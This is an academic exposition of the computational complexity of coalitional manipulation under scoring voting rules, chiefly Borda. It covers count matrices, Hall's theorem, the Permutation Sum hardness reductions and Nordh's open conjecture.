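A single argument covers all the vectors because the numbers from the Partition instance are encoded in the weights, while the vector stays the same for every instance. The vector only needs two unequal scores below first place, so that a voter who ranks p first can still choose which of the other candidates get more points.

The numbers have to be large, however, because Partition is easy when they are small. A fast algorithm goes through the list and records every total it can reach. For 3, 3, 2, the set of totals grows from {0} to {0, 3}, then {0, 3, 6}, then {0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8}. The set never contains more than 2K + 1 totals, so the algorithm is fast unless K is huge.

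This method also solves weighted manipulation with three candidates. Let W be the manipulators' total weight and x the total weight of those who rank a second. The manipulators need a reachable x for which α2x ≤ A(a) and α2(W − x) ≤ A(b). For a hundred shareholders with a million votes between them, the search takes about a hundred million simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The method extends to any fixed number of candidates by recording the combinations of points that the rivals could receive, although there are many more of these. NP-completeness therefore gives little protection to a three-candidate election with weights of this size. It matters when the weights are exponentially large compared with the number of manipulators.

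Wherever weighted manipulation is NP-hard, Conitzer and colleagues show that it is also NP-hard to decide whether p has any chance of winning when some votes are uncertain. Their proof replaces each manipulator with a voter of the same weight whose ranking is random, with every ranking equally likely. Then p has some chance of winning exactly when the original manipulators could have made p win. They extend the result to a single manipulator who is uncertain about the other ballots, and to votes of equal weight, but the equal votes must be correlated. Equal voters who are certain to vote alike are equivalent to one weighted voter, so this extension does not show that uncertainty about independent equal votes makes manipulation hard.

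### Equal votes with a fixed number of candidates

If the n manipulators have one vote each, then x in the three-candidate condition can be any whole number from 0 to n. With α2 > 0, they succeed exactly when neither allowance is negative and

⌊A(a)/α2⌋ + ⌊A(b)/α2⌋ ≥ n,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The first term is the number of times they can safely rank a second, and the other is the same for b. What was an NP-complete problem with weights now takes two divisions and an addition.

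For any other fixed number of candidates m, the manipulators can still try every combination of ballots in polynomial time. Conitzer and colleagues bound the number of combinations by (n + 1)^(m!), since between 0 and n manipulators cast each of the m! possible ballots.

The exponent grows so fast that this algorithm soon becomes useless in practice. Even counting only ballots that rank p first, 100 manipulators have about 97 million combinations with four candidates and about 5 × 10^24 with five. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra describe a better method, which they credit to earlier work by Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra. It uses an integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each of the m! rankings has one unknown, the number of manipulators who cast it. The unknowns must add up to n, and no rival may finish ahead of p. Solving such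 programs is NP-complete in general, but Lenstra's algorithm takes polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed.

The running time of this method depends on the number of digits in n, not on n itself, so the problem stays in P even if the coalition is very large. With a fixed number of candidates, large numbers alone therefore do not make manipulation hard. The weighted problem is hard because the weights are large and a manipulator cannot split their weight among different rankings.

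A hardness proof for weighted votes does not carry over to equal votes, as veto shows. Manipulation under veto is NP-complete for three candidates when votes are weighted, but it can be solved in polynomial time for any number of candidates when votes are equal. To keep a rival c within its allowance A(c), the n manipulators must rank c last on at least n − A(c) ballots, if that number is positive. Each ballot has one last place, so they can succeed exactly when these requirements add up to at most n.

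Hardness does carry over from equal votes to weighted votes, because equal votes are the special case in which every weight is 1. But this doesn't help classify rules for equal votes. Dichotomy theorems for weighted votes also exist for bribery and control, yet Hemaspaandra and Schnoor describe the equal-vote problem as much harder to analyse. A hardness proof for equal votes cannot use large weights, so the difficulty has to come from the rivals' allowances and the way that many candidates share the places on each ballot.

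## Which score totals a coalition can produce

When votes count equally, a candidate's total depends only on how many times it appears in each place, not on which manipulators put it there. This makes it possible to determine exactly which lists of totals n ballots can produce under any scoring vector, without going through the ballots.

### Counting places

For a set of n ballots, let N(c, i) be the number of manipulators who put candidate c in place i. These numbers form the count matrix N, with a row for each candidate and a column for each place. Every row sums to n, because each manipulator puts the candidate somewhere. Every column also sums to n, because each ballot has one candidate in each place. Candidate c receives

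N(c, 1)α1 + N(c, 2)α2 + ... + N(c, m)αm

points, so the full list of totals is the matrix product Nα. Here is an example with three manipulators, four candidates and the vector (5, 2, 1, 0):

| Candidate | 1st (5 points) | 2nd (2 points) | 3rd (1 point) | 4th (0 points) | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

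Other work, such as *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025), calls this count matrix a position matrix. It contains less information than the ballots. For example, the pair of ballots a > b > c > d and b > a > d > c has the same count matrix as the pair a > b > d > c and b > a > c > d. Every scoring rule gives the two pairs the same score totals because, as *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections* (Boehmer, Cai and colleagues, 2023) points out, the matrix contains all the information that scoring rules need.

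A list of totals is a feasible score vector if and only if it equals Nα for some m × m matrix N of non-negative whole numbers whose rows and columns all sum to n. Any n ballots have such a matrix, so every feasible score vector has this form. The converse needs a proof that every such matrix comes from n ballots.

### From counts to ballots

The proof uses Hall's marriage theorem. Suppose several people each have a list of items they would accept, and each must get a different item from their own list. This is impossible if some group of k people has fewer than k different items on their lists combined. By Hall's theorem, this is the only obstacle, so a suitable assignment exists if every group of k people has at least k different items on their combined lists.

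Here the people are the candidates and the items are the places. Place i is on candidate c's list exactly when N(c, i) is positive. If the lists of any k candidates contain j different places between them, then all the positive entries in those candidates' rows lie in j columns. The k rows sum to kn in total and the j columns sum to jn, so kn ≤ jn and j is at least k. Hall's condition therefore holds, and every candidate can take a different place from its own list. Since there are m candidates and m places, this assignment is a complete ballot.

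Next, subtract 1 from each entry that the ballot uses. No entry becomes negative, and every row and column now sums to n − 1. The same argument gives another ballot, and after n rounds the matrix contains only zeros. Together, the n ballots have exactly the counts in the original matrix. This argument doesn't use the scoring vector, so the theorem holds for any score gaps.

In the example, a can go first or fourth, b first or third, c second or fourth, and d anywhere but first. One possible ballot is a > c > b > d. After subtracting it from the matrix, we can choose a > d > b > c, which leaves b > c > d > a. Filling a ballot carelessly can fail. For example, if a goes first, c second and d third, no allowed position is left for b. Standard matching algorithms avoid this problem in polynomial time. Once a ballot is complete, it never needs to be changed, because the remaining matrix always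 meets the conditions of the theorem.

Leep and Myerson (1999), in *Marriage, Magic, and Solitaire*, illustrate the argument with a card game. The player deals a full deck face up into 13 columns of four cards and tries to pick one card from each column so that the 13 cards include every denomination. This is possible for any deal. Removing the chosen cards leaves three cards in each column and three of each denomination, so the player can repeat this until the deck runs out. If the columns are candidates and the denominations are places, each of the four rounds yields a ballot. The underlying theorem, which Leep and Myerson credit to the mathematician Dénes Kőnig, is not specific to voting.

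A coalition can also keep the number of different ballots small. If one subtracts each ballot from the matrix as many times as possible before looking for another, every round turns at least one entry into zero, so at most m² − 2m + 2 different rankings are needed. For five candidates this is 17 of the 120 possible rankings, even with a million manipulators. Some matrices need the maximum number. For example, one matrix for three candidates and only seven ballots requires five of the six possible rankings. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) gives the details of an algorithm that finds such a set of ballots in time at most proportional to m^4.5.

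Finding one set of ballots that produces a given matrix is therefore easy, but Boehmer, Cai and colleagues prove that counting all such sets is #P-complete, even for three ballots. This makes it as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. Manipulators need only one set, so the difficulty of counting does not hinder them.

### Relaxed manipulation matrices

The same theorem entered the study of manipulation in a different form. In *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation*, Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2010) write the manipulators' ballots as a table with a row for each manipulator and a column for each candidate. Each entry is the number of points that manipulator gives that candidate. In real ballots, every row contains each score in the vector exactly once. In what they later named a relaxed manipulation matrix, a row may repeat or omit scores, as long as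 the whole table contains n copies of each, where n is the number of manipulators. Each column's sum must still stay within that candidate's allowance.

Their theorem states that one can always rearrange a relaxed table into real ballots without changing any column sum. The left half of this table shows a relaxed version of the example, and the right half shows the three ballots found above:

| Row | a | b | c | d | a, rearranged | b, rearranged | c, rearranged | d, rearranged |
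|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

No row of the left table is a possible ballot. The first row, for instance, gives 5 points to two candidates. But each column has three entries and each score appears three times, so counting how often each score occurs in each column gives the earlier count matrix. In their proof, Davies and colleagues build the new table one row at a time, using Hall's theorem to pick one entry from each column.

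They state the theorem for Borda, where every place has its own score. When several places carry the same score, the same proof works if the copies are labeled by place. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor group the places by score level, so a level that fills three places on a ballot supplies 3n scores. Their proof leaves a small gap because it requires different candidates only at the lower levels and doesn't constrain who receives the top score. Suppose two manipulators each have two bottom places to fill, and the counts put rival a there twice and rivals b and c there once each. Choosing b and c for one ballot satisfies the proof's condition, but then a would have to fill both bottom places on the other. Including the top level in the condition closes the gap, because the counts give a no top place, so a must be at the bottom of both ballots.

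In its relaxed form, manipulation resembles a packing problem. *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s Voting Rules* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) compares the scores to objects and the candidates to bins whose capacities are the allowances. Unlike in ordinary bin packing, the capacities differ and every bin must receive exactly n objects. The manipulators can assign scores in any order without tracking which ballot each one belongs to, and the paper's heuristics exploit this freedom.

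None of this works when manipulators have different weights, because counting places then no longer determines the totals.

### Manipulation as a search for a matrix

Since every manipulator can rank p first, p's row in the count matrix is (n, 0, ..., 0). Deleting this row and the column for first place leaves a smaller matrix for the m − 1 rivals and the places from 2 to m, whose rows and columns still sum to n. The manipulators can make p win exactly when there is such a matrix with

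N(c, 2)α2 + ... + N(c, m)αm ≤ A(c)

for every rival c. Yang and Guo (2013), in *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems*, call the Borda version of this problem Filling Magic Matrix.

This search is much smaller than one over ballots. The integer program described earlier for a fixed number of candidates has one unknown for each ranking, so ten candidates give 362,880 unknowns even if p is always ranked first. The matrix for the nine rivals has 81 unknowns. The smaller search lowers the proven bound on the running time for Borda, but Yang and Guo's bound for k rivals is still roughly 2^(9k² log k), which is enormous even for nine rivals.

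Another algorithm goes through the rivals one by one and records which combinations of leftover scores are possible. Before each new rival, it needs only the number of copies of each score that earlier rivals have received. With n manipulators and m candidates, there are at most (n + 1)^(m−1) such records. For two manipulators and 20 candidates, this is about 1.2 billion, far fewer than the number of ballots a single manipulator could cast. The method works for any scoring vector, but the number of records grows exponentially with the number of candidates.

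A polynomial-time procedure can assemble the ballots for any count matrix N, so the hard part of manipulation is deciding which totals Nα are possible when the entries of N must be whole numbers. If fractions were allowed, the conditions would form a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time, and the prefix-sum test would be enough to check an exact list of totals.

### Two obstacles

A very small case shows how the whole-number requirement can get in the way. Take three candidates, two ballots and the vector (3, 1, 0). The totals must add up to 8, and no candidate can receive more than 6. Apart from the order of the candidates, eight lists of non-negative whole numbers meet these conditions, and all eight pass the prefix-sum test. Only five of them are feasible:

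| Totals | How the two ballots could produce them | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 0) | 3+3, 1+1, 0+0 | Yes |
| (6, 1, 1) | 3+3, 1+0, 0+1 | Yes |
| (5, 3, 0) | No two scores add up to 5 | No |
| (5, 2, 1) | No two scores add up to 5 | No |
| (4, 4, 0) | 3+1, 1+3, 0+0 | Yes |
| (4, 3, 1) | 3+1, 0+3, 1+0 | Yes |
| (4, 2, 2) | 3+1, 1+1, 1+1 would need five 1s | No |
| (3, 3, 2) | 3+0, 0+3, 1+1 | Yes |

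The totals (5, 2, 1) are impossible because two scores from this vector can add up to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6, but never to 5, whatever the other candidates receive. We call it an arithmetic obstacle when some candidate's total is not a sum of n entries of the vector.

The totals (4, 2, 2) fail for a different reason. A candidate can get 4 points only as 3+1 and 2 points only as 1+1, so the three totals together require five 1s, but two ballots contain only two. We call this the supply obstacle. Each total is attainable on its own, but n ballots don't contain the scores needed to reach all of them at once.

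Doubling the number of ballots and all the totals removes both obstacles here. Four ballots can produce (10, 4, 2), as 3+3+3+1, 3+1+0+0 and 1+1+0+0, and they can produce (8, 4, 4), as 3+3+1+1, 3+1+0+0 and 3+1+0+0. Two manipulators could therefore reach the original totals if each could cast two ballots of half weight.

Suppose a candidate p is added and the scoring vector is (5, 3, 1, 0). Two manipulators rank p first and have 8 points to divide among three rivals. If the rivals' allowances are 5, 2 and 1, the sum is 8, but the rival with an allowance of 5 can receive at most 4. This lowers the sum to 7, so p cannot win. If the allowances are 4, 2 and 2, each is attainable and the sum is 8, but p still cannot win. Manipulators can deal with the arithmetic obstacle by lowering each rival's allowance separately to the nearest attainable total, which is quick if the scores are not too large.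 To detect the supply obstacle, they have to consider the rivals together.

### What uneven gaps do

A coalition may be unable to produce some totals when the gaps between scores are uneven. With equal gaps, one can rescale the vector to (m−1, ..., 1, 0), and n ballots can then give a candidate any whole number of points from 0 to n(m−1). A coalition can sometimes reach every total despite uneven gaps. Under (4, 3, 1, 0), a single ballot cannot give a candidate 2 points, but two ballots can give a candidate any total from 0 to 8.

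Finding which totals a coalition can produce is a postage stamp problem, which asks what amounts one can make with at most n stamps from a fixed set of values. *The Frobenius postage stamp problem, and beyond* (2020) shows that for large n, after dividing out any common factor, one can make every amount up to the maximum except for a fixed pattern of exceptions near each end. For sets of three values, this holds for every n. Under (3, 1, 0), for example, the only missing total is 3n − 1, which is 5 for two ballots and 8 for three.

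*A tight structure theorem for sumsets* (2020) proves a bound on how large n must be. For the Formula One points with at least 11 candidates, 16 ballots are enough. A candidate can then receive every total from 0 to 25n except 12, all within 18 points of the maximum. With many manipulators and a fixed vector, arithmetic therefore rules out few totals.

The restriction on possible totals matters much more when there are few manipulators and the scores are far apart. Suppose 20 candidates compete under the scoring vector (2^18, 2^17, ..., 2, 1, 0). Two ballots can then give a candidate only 192 different totals, out of more than 500,000 whole numbers between 0 and the maximum.

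The supply obstacle can arise even when the scores are evenly spaced. Under Borda with six candidates, the vector is (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0), and two ballots cannot produce the totals (7, 7, 7, 3, 3, 3). These totals sum to 30, as required, and pass the prefix-sum test. Each can also be formed from two scores in two ways: 7 as 5+2 or 4+3, and 3 as 3+0 or 2+1. But the two ballots contain two 5s and two 4s. None of these four scores fits into a total of 3, and a total of 7 has room for only one of them, so four candidates would need a total of 7 and there are only three.

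A real coalition can fail with the same numbers. With seven candidates under Borda, two manipulators give p both of their 6s and have 30 points to divide among six rivals. If the rivals' allowances are 7, 7, 7, 3, 3 and 3, p cannot win, although the allowances add up to exactly 30. Since Borda has no arithmetic obstacle, any computational difficulty in manipulating it must come from the limited supply of scores, because each manipulator can award each score only once.

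## Why two Borda manipulators already face a hard problem

Two Borda manipulators can fail even when their rivals' allowances add up to enough points. Such failures don't prove that the problem is hard, because there might be a quick way to recognise them all. *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation* (Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia, 2010) reported that researchers had settled the complexity of unweighted coalitional manipulation for almost all prominent voting rules, "with the glaring exception of Borda". Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein had conjectured in 2008 that manipulating Borda was NP-complete, but until 2010 nobody had found any scoring rule that was hard to manipulate with unweighted votes.

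### A rule built to be hard

Xia and colleagues supplied the first example by designing a scoring rule for the purpose. For every whole number K, its vector for 8K² + 1 candidates is as follows:

| Score | Number of places with that score |
|---|---|
| 10K | 1 |
| 10K − 1, 10K − 2, ..., 9K | 2K each |
| 7K | 2K² |
| 3K | 2K² |
| K, K − 1, ..., 1 | 2K each |

For example, when K = 1, the vector for nine candidates is (10, 9, 9, 7, 7, 3, 3, 1, 1). When the number of candidates does not have the form 8K² + 1, the rule can use any vector. Manipulating this rule is NP-complete even for two manipulators.

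The proof starts from Numerical Matching with Target Sums, a known NP-complete problem. The input is two lists of l numbers and a list of l targets, and the question is whether one can pair the numbers in the first list with those in the second so that the sums are exactly the targets. The election has one rival for each target, with an allowance equal to that target. K is at least as large as every target, so these rivals can take only the lowest places, worth 1 to K points.

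The ballots contain far more of these low scores than the matching problem has numbers, so the proof adds other rivals to use up the surplus. Each added rival has an allowance of 3K + e, where e is one of the surplus scores, and must receive 3K points on one ballot and e on the other. The scores left for the target rivals are then exactly the numbers in the two lists. The large gaps between scores prevent rivals from taking places meant for another group. For instance, no rival in either group can take a place worth 7K, because none has an allowance above 4K.

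Xia and colleagues thought their rule was similar enough to Borda to support the conjecture that Borda was also hard to manipulate, even though the proof for their rule depends on these uneven gaps.

### Permutation Sum

The hardness proofs for Borda use a more restricted matching problem called Permutation Sum. Its input is a list of whole numbers X1, ..., Xq that add up to q(q + 1). The question is whether there are two permutations σ and π of the numbers 1 to q such that σ(i) + π(i) = Xi for every i. The total must be q(q + 1) because each permutation adds up to q(q + 1)/2.

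For X = (3, 4, 5), the permutations (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) are a solution. There is no solution for X = (5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9), which is the earlier six-candidate example of the supply obstacle under Borda, with 2 added to every total because each manipulator's scores now start at 1 instead of 0.

Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra proved in 2004, in a paper on scheduling jobs on two machines, that Permutation Sum is strongly NP-complete. "Strongly" means that the problem remains NP-complete when all the numbers are small, here no larger than 2q. A reduction to unweighted votes requires this property because it cannot encode large numbers as weights. Partition, which the hardness proofs for weighted votes reduce from, does not have it.

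### The reduction to Borda

Davies and colleagues turn a Permutation Sum instance into an election with q + 3 candidates: p, a rival ai for each number Xi, and two extra rivals, b and d. First place is worth q + 2 points, so two manipulators can add 2(q + 2) to p's score. The honest ballots produce these scores, for some number C:

- p has C points.
- Each ai has C + 2(q + 2) − Xi points.
- b has C + 2(q + 2) points.
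- d has at most C points.

The allowance of ai is therefore Xi, b's is zero, and d's is large enough for d to take any place below p.

One can build the honest ballots in pairs, using a method that Davies and colleagues credit to McGarvey. To raise a candidate c, one voter ranks c first, d second and the others in some fixed order. A second voter ranks the others first, in reverse order, then c and then d. With m candidates, this pair of ballots gives c m points, d m − 2 and everyone else m − 1, so c gains two points on d and one on every other candidate. Repeating such pairs produces any required differences among the other candidates.

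This takes (q + 1)(q + 4) pairs. Davies and colleagues say the number of honest voters is proportional to m, but with this construction it grows with m². That is still polynomial, so the proof still holds.

If permutations σ and π solve the Permutation Sum instance, both manipulators rank p first, d second and b last. One gives each ai a score of σ(i) and the other gives it π(i). Each ai then receives exactly its allowance, and p wins the tie.

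Now suppose that the manipulators can make p win. Since b cannot receive any points, both must rank b last. On each ballot, this leaves the scores 1 to q + 1 for d and the q rivals ai. The rivals must receive at least 1 + 2 + ... + q = q(q + 1)/2 points from each manipulator, or q(q + 1) in total, which is exactly the sum of their allowances. They must therefore get the scores 1 to q on both ballots, with q + 1 going to d. Each rival must also receive exactly its allowance, because if one received less, another would have to receive more than its own. The two ballots therefore give a solution to the Permutation Sum instance.

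For X = (3, 4, 5), there are six candidates and the vector is (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0). The honest ballots need to put a1, a2, a3 and b ahead of p by 7, 6, 5 and 10 points, which takes 28 pairs, or 56 ballots. The manipulators can then vote p > d > a2 > a3 > a1 > b and p > d > a3 > a1 > a2 > b:

| Candidate | Points from honest ballots | Allowance | From the first manipulator | From the second manipulator | Final total |
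|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 140 | – | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| a1 | 147 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 150 |
| a2 | 146 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 150 |
| a3 | 145 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 150 |
| b | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| d | 112 | 38 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

The same construction turns (5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9) into an election with nine candidates and 140 honest ballots, in which the manipulators cannot succeed.

### Three honest voters are enough

Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently proved the same theorem in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, also from 2011, using a different reduction from Permutation Sum. Their reduction needs only three honest voters but many more candidates.

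This reduction sets the allowance of the i-th rival to 2q − Xi instead of placing b last on both ballots. The allowances add up to q(q − 1), which is the fewest points that two manipulators can give q rivals. The q rivals must therefore take the last q places on both ballots. Dummy candidates fill the places between them and p.

The difficult part is producing the right allowances with three ballots. Let M be the number of rivals, including the dummies, and put p in place 3M/4 on every honest ballot. Take a rival with allowance G who is the x-th rival with that allowance and has r others before it in the full list. The honest voters put this rival in the following places:

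- M/4 − 2qx + G on the first ballot
- r + 1 on the second
- 2qx − r − 1 on the third

The term 2qx gives rivals with equal allowances different places on the first ballot. The other two ballots cancel its effect, so a rival's three places always add up to M/4 + G. This puts the rival exactly G points behind p once both manipulators have ranked p first.

The number of dummies is 8q times the largest number of rivals who share an allowance, which leaves enough room for this spacing. The list X = (3, 4, 5) must first be extended to twelve numbers so that the places are whole numbers. The resulting election has 109 candidates and three honest voters, compared with six candidates and 56 honest voters in the other proof.

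Betzler and colleagues extend the result to every larger number of honest voters, and to elections in which p must be the only winner.

Borda is therefore hard to manipulate even though all its score gaps are equal. This shows that coalitional manipulation can be hard without uneven gaps, although the first hard rule relied on them. Large gaps in that rule force rivals into particular places. The Borda proofs force the placements by leaving no slack in the allowances, so the only obstacle is the limited supply of scores.

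Both Borda proofs depend on the lack of slack. Two manipulators must give any j rivals a total of at least j(j − 1) points, so the j smallest allowances must add up to at least that much. Betzler and colleagues show that if this sum is at least 50% larger than the minimum for every j, the manipulators can succeed, and a simple greedy method finds their ballots. They think a realistic election is unlikely to be as tight as the ones in their reduction.

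### What a small number of voters rules out

Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one feature of the input, called the parameter, is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) multiplied by a fixed power of the input size, where k is the parameter and f can be any computable function. Borda manipulation is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of candidates, because the integer program described earlier then has a limited number of unknowns.

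Bounding the number of voters, k, does not make the problem tractable unless P = NP. The problem is NP-complete even with three honest voters and two manipulators, so an algorithm that ran in time f(k) multiplied by a fixed power of the input size would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time when k = 5. So would an algorithm whose exponent depends on k, since that exponent is also constant when k = 5.

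Unless P = NP, any algorithm for Borda manipulation must therefore take more than polynomial time as the number of candidates m grows, even with only five voters. Such an algorithm can still be much faster than trying every ballot. Betzler and colleagues asked whether the case of two manipulators could be solved faster than in time proportional to m!. The algorithm described earlier that records combinations of leftover scores achieves this, because it needs at most 3^(m−1) records for two manipulators.

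Neither proof shows that Borda is hard for coalitions of exactly three, or of any other fixed size above two. The problem is NP-complete when n is part of the input, because that includes the case n = 2, but a rule could in principle be hard for two manipulators and easy for three. The same method would work for larger coalitions if Permutation Sum with three or more permutations were known to be NP-hard. Betzler and colleagues report that Yu was convinced in 1996 that he could prove this, but he died in 2002 and no proof had appeared. It was still open in 2020, according to *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda*.

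### Two manipulators against two honest voters

That 2020 paper, by Shen, Tang and Deng, settles the case of fewer than three honest voters. With two honest voters who have one vote each, the manipulators can always succeed. Each manipulator reverses a different honest voter's ballot, then moves p to the top. A ballot and its reverse together give every candidate m − 1 points, so every candidate has 2(m − 1) points before p is moved. Moving p up cannot raise any rival's score, so no rival finishes ahead of p.

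Shen, Tang and Deng then give one honest voter weight w, while the other honest voter and both manipulators keep weight 1. If w is at most 1, the same strategy always works, because p gets 2(m − 1) points from the manipulators alone and no rival can finish with more than that. The problem is NP-hard for every fixed rational w above 1.

The hardness proofs again use Permutation Sum. For w = 2, a list of q numbers produces an election with 7q + 1 candidates, so (3, 4, 5) produces one with 22. Replacing the voter of weight 2 with two equal voters gives another proof that three honest voters are enough for hardness. As w approaches 1, the construction needs longer lists, with more than 3/(w − 1) numbers, which means more than 300 for w = 1.01. The problem remains NP-hard because, for any fixed w, only finitely many lists are too short.

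With two manipulators and equally weighted votes, the manipulators always succeed if there are at most two honest voters. For any fixed number of honest voters that is three or more, deciding whether they can succeed is NP-complete.

Shen, Tang and Deng conjecture that, with several manipulators and several honest voters, Borda manipulation is hard exactly when the manipulators have less total weight than the honest voters. Unless P = NP, this is false in general when the manipulators may have different weights. In Conitzer and Sandholm's reduction from Partition, described earlier, the manipulators have a total weight of 12K and the honest voters only 12K − 2, yet the problem is NP-hard.

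The conjecture could still hold when each manipulator has one vote, as in the cases the paper studies. If each honest voter also has one vote, half of the conjecture is easy to prove. When there are at least as many manipulators as honest voters, one manipulator can cast the reverse of each honest ballot with p moved to the top, and any remaining manipulators can rank p first. With n manipulators, p then receives at least n(m − 1) points, and no rival can receive more than that. The other half says that smaller coalitions face a hard problem, and it remains unproved for coalitions of three or more.

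### When all the allowances are different

Davies and colleagues report a conjecture by Gustav Nordh that the problem with two manipulators is solvable in polynomial time when no two rivals have the same allowance. In terms of Permutation Sum, the conjecture is that if the numbers Xi are all different, a solution exists exactly when, for every t, the t smallest numbers add up to at least t(t + 1), with equality at t = q.

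This condition is necessary for any list, since t different numbers from each permutation add up to at least t(t + 1)/2. But it is not sufficient when numbers repeat. For example, the list (5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9) meets the condition at every t but has no solution.

If the conjecture is true, two manipulators whose rivals all have different allowances only need to sort the allowances and check that, for every j, the j smallest add up to at least j(j − 1). The allowances may add up to more than the number of points the manipulators have to give, because different allowances that pass this check can always be lowered to different totals that still pass it and add up to exactly that number.

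The known hardness proofs produce elections very far from this case. Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra's proof ultimately starts from 3-Partition, the problem of dividing a list of numbers into groups of three with equal sums. According to Betzler and colleagues' counts, six numbers averaging about 13 lead to an election with 240 rivals, not counting dummies. Of these, 160 have the same allowance and another 74 share a second one. If Nordh is right, every hardness proof for two manipulators must produce elections with repeated allowances, unless P = NP.

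The conjecture about Permutation Sum is a special case of one from combinatorics. In *Perfect Skolem sets*, Nordh studied sequences in which each number k appears twice, exactly k places apart, such as 4, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 1, 1. He conjectured a simple test for which sets of different numbers can form such a sequence, and confirmed it by computer for all sets of up to 20 numbers.

Bebeacua, Mansour and colleagues (2005) independently arrived at an equivalent conjecture in *On the X-rays of permutations*. They represent a permutation as a square grid with one mark in each row and column, and its X-ray lists the number of marks on each diagonal running from lower left to upper right. All cells on each diagonal have the same sum of row and column numbers, so finding a permutation with a given X-ray is the same problem as Permutation Sum. The numbers Xi are all different when no diagonal has more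 than one mark.

The conjecture remains open. *Relating tournaments and permutations with xrays* (Davis and Schroeder, 2026) describes the progress since 2005 as "modest headway" and notes that nobody knows whether the case with different numbers is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm might exist even if the conjecture is false. *A note on X-rays of permutations* (Nordh, 2017) presents finding one as a separate problem and a modest step towards a proof.

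The strongest recent result concerns a version that allows fractions. Li, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Binary X-rays of doubly stochastic matrices*, replace the marks in the grid with non-negative numbers that add up to 1 in every row and column. They prove that such a grid always exists if the required totals are all different and meet Nordh's condition. In voting terms, each rival can be split into parts that reach the same total with different pairs of scores, as long as the parts of all rivals together use each score on each ballot exactly once.

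Even this version can fail when totals repeat, as the list (5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9) has no fractional solution either. Making 5 or 9 from two numbers between 1 and 6 always takes a 3 or a 4, so the six totals need six of these numbers. Two permutations contain only four, and dividing the rivals into parts does not add any. When the totals are all different, the remaining question is whether a fractional solution always implies a whole-number solution. Nordh conjectured in 2017 that it does, and a proof would settle the original conjecture when combined with the theorem of Li and colleagues.

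## When a prefix-sum test is enough and when it fails

The prefix-sum test is the quickest check on a proposed list of totals. The list passes if, for every t, the t largest totals sum to at most n(α1 + ... + αt), with equality when t = m. Every feasible score vector passes, because any t candidates occupy t different places on each ballot, and the best t places are worth α1 + ... + αt. The test requires only sorting and adding, so it is fast even with millions of candidates.

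Manipulators only have to keep each rival within its allowance, not give it an exact total, so the test becomes that, for every j, the j smallest allowances must sum to at least n times the sum of the j lowest scores in the vector. If whole-number allowances meet this condition, one can lower them a point at a time until they pass the original test for the scores α2, ..., αm. This process can get stuck early only if every rival belongs to a group whose allowances already sum to the minimum for a group of that size. The union of two such groups is also such a group, so the allowances of all the rivals would already sum to the minimum, leaving nothing to lower.

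For some scoring vectors, but not all, every whole-number list that passes the test is feasible, so a coalition can solve the manipulation problem by sorting.

### The permutahedron

The test is an instance of majorisation, which compares how unequal two lists of numbers are. One list majorises another if both have the same sum and, for every t, its t largest entries sum to at least as much as the other's. In *Coxeter tournaments*, Kolesnik and Sanchez (2023) informally describe the majorised list as at most as "spread out" as the other. A list of totals passes the prefix-sum test exactly when it is majorised by (nα1, ..., nαm), the totals of n identical ballots. These are the most unequal totals a coalition can produce.

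Majorisation also has a geometric meaning, since Richard Rado proved in 1952 that the scoring vector majorises exactly the points in its permutahedron. The permutahedron is the convex hull of the vector's rearrangements, which is the set of all their weighted averages when each rearrangement is treated as a point with m coordinates. For (2, 1, 0) it is a hexagon centred at (1, 1, 1), with one corner for each of the six rankings. For four-candidate Borda it is a solid with 24 corners.

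For n ballots, the convex hull of the feasible score vectors is the permutahedron scaled up by a factor of n. Every feasible score vector lies in this larger permutahedron, because dividing its totals by n gives an average of n rankings. Each corner is feasible, because n identical ballots produce it.

To see that the test describes this shape exactly, suppose that a list of totals passes but lies outside it. Then one can give each candidate a weight so that the weighted sum of the totals is larger than for any point inside the shape. Number the candidates so that w1 ≥ w2 ≥ ... ≥ wm, and write St for the combined total of candidates 1 to t. The weighted sum equals

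(w1 − w2)S1 + (w2 − w3)S2 + ... + (wm−1 − wm)Sm−1 + wmSm.

The test limits each St to n(α1 + ... + αt) and fixes Sm. Since the differences between weights are all nonnegative, the weighted sum is at most its value when all n ballots rank the candidates in the order 1, 2, ..., m. The scores from those ballots are a corner of the shape, which contradicts the choice of weights.

The argument does not depend on the gaps between scores, so the prefix-sum test describes the convex hull of the feasible score vectors for every scoring rule. A list of scores passes the test exactly when the manipulators could produce it if they could split each vote among several rankings.

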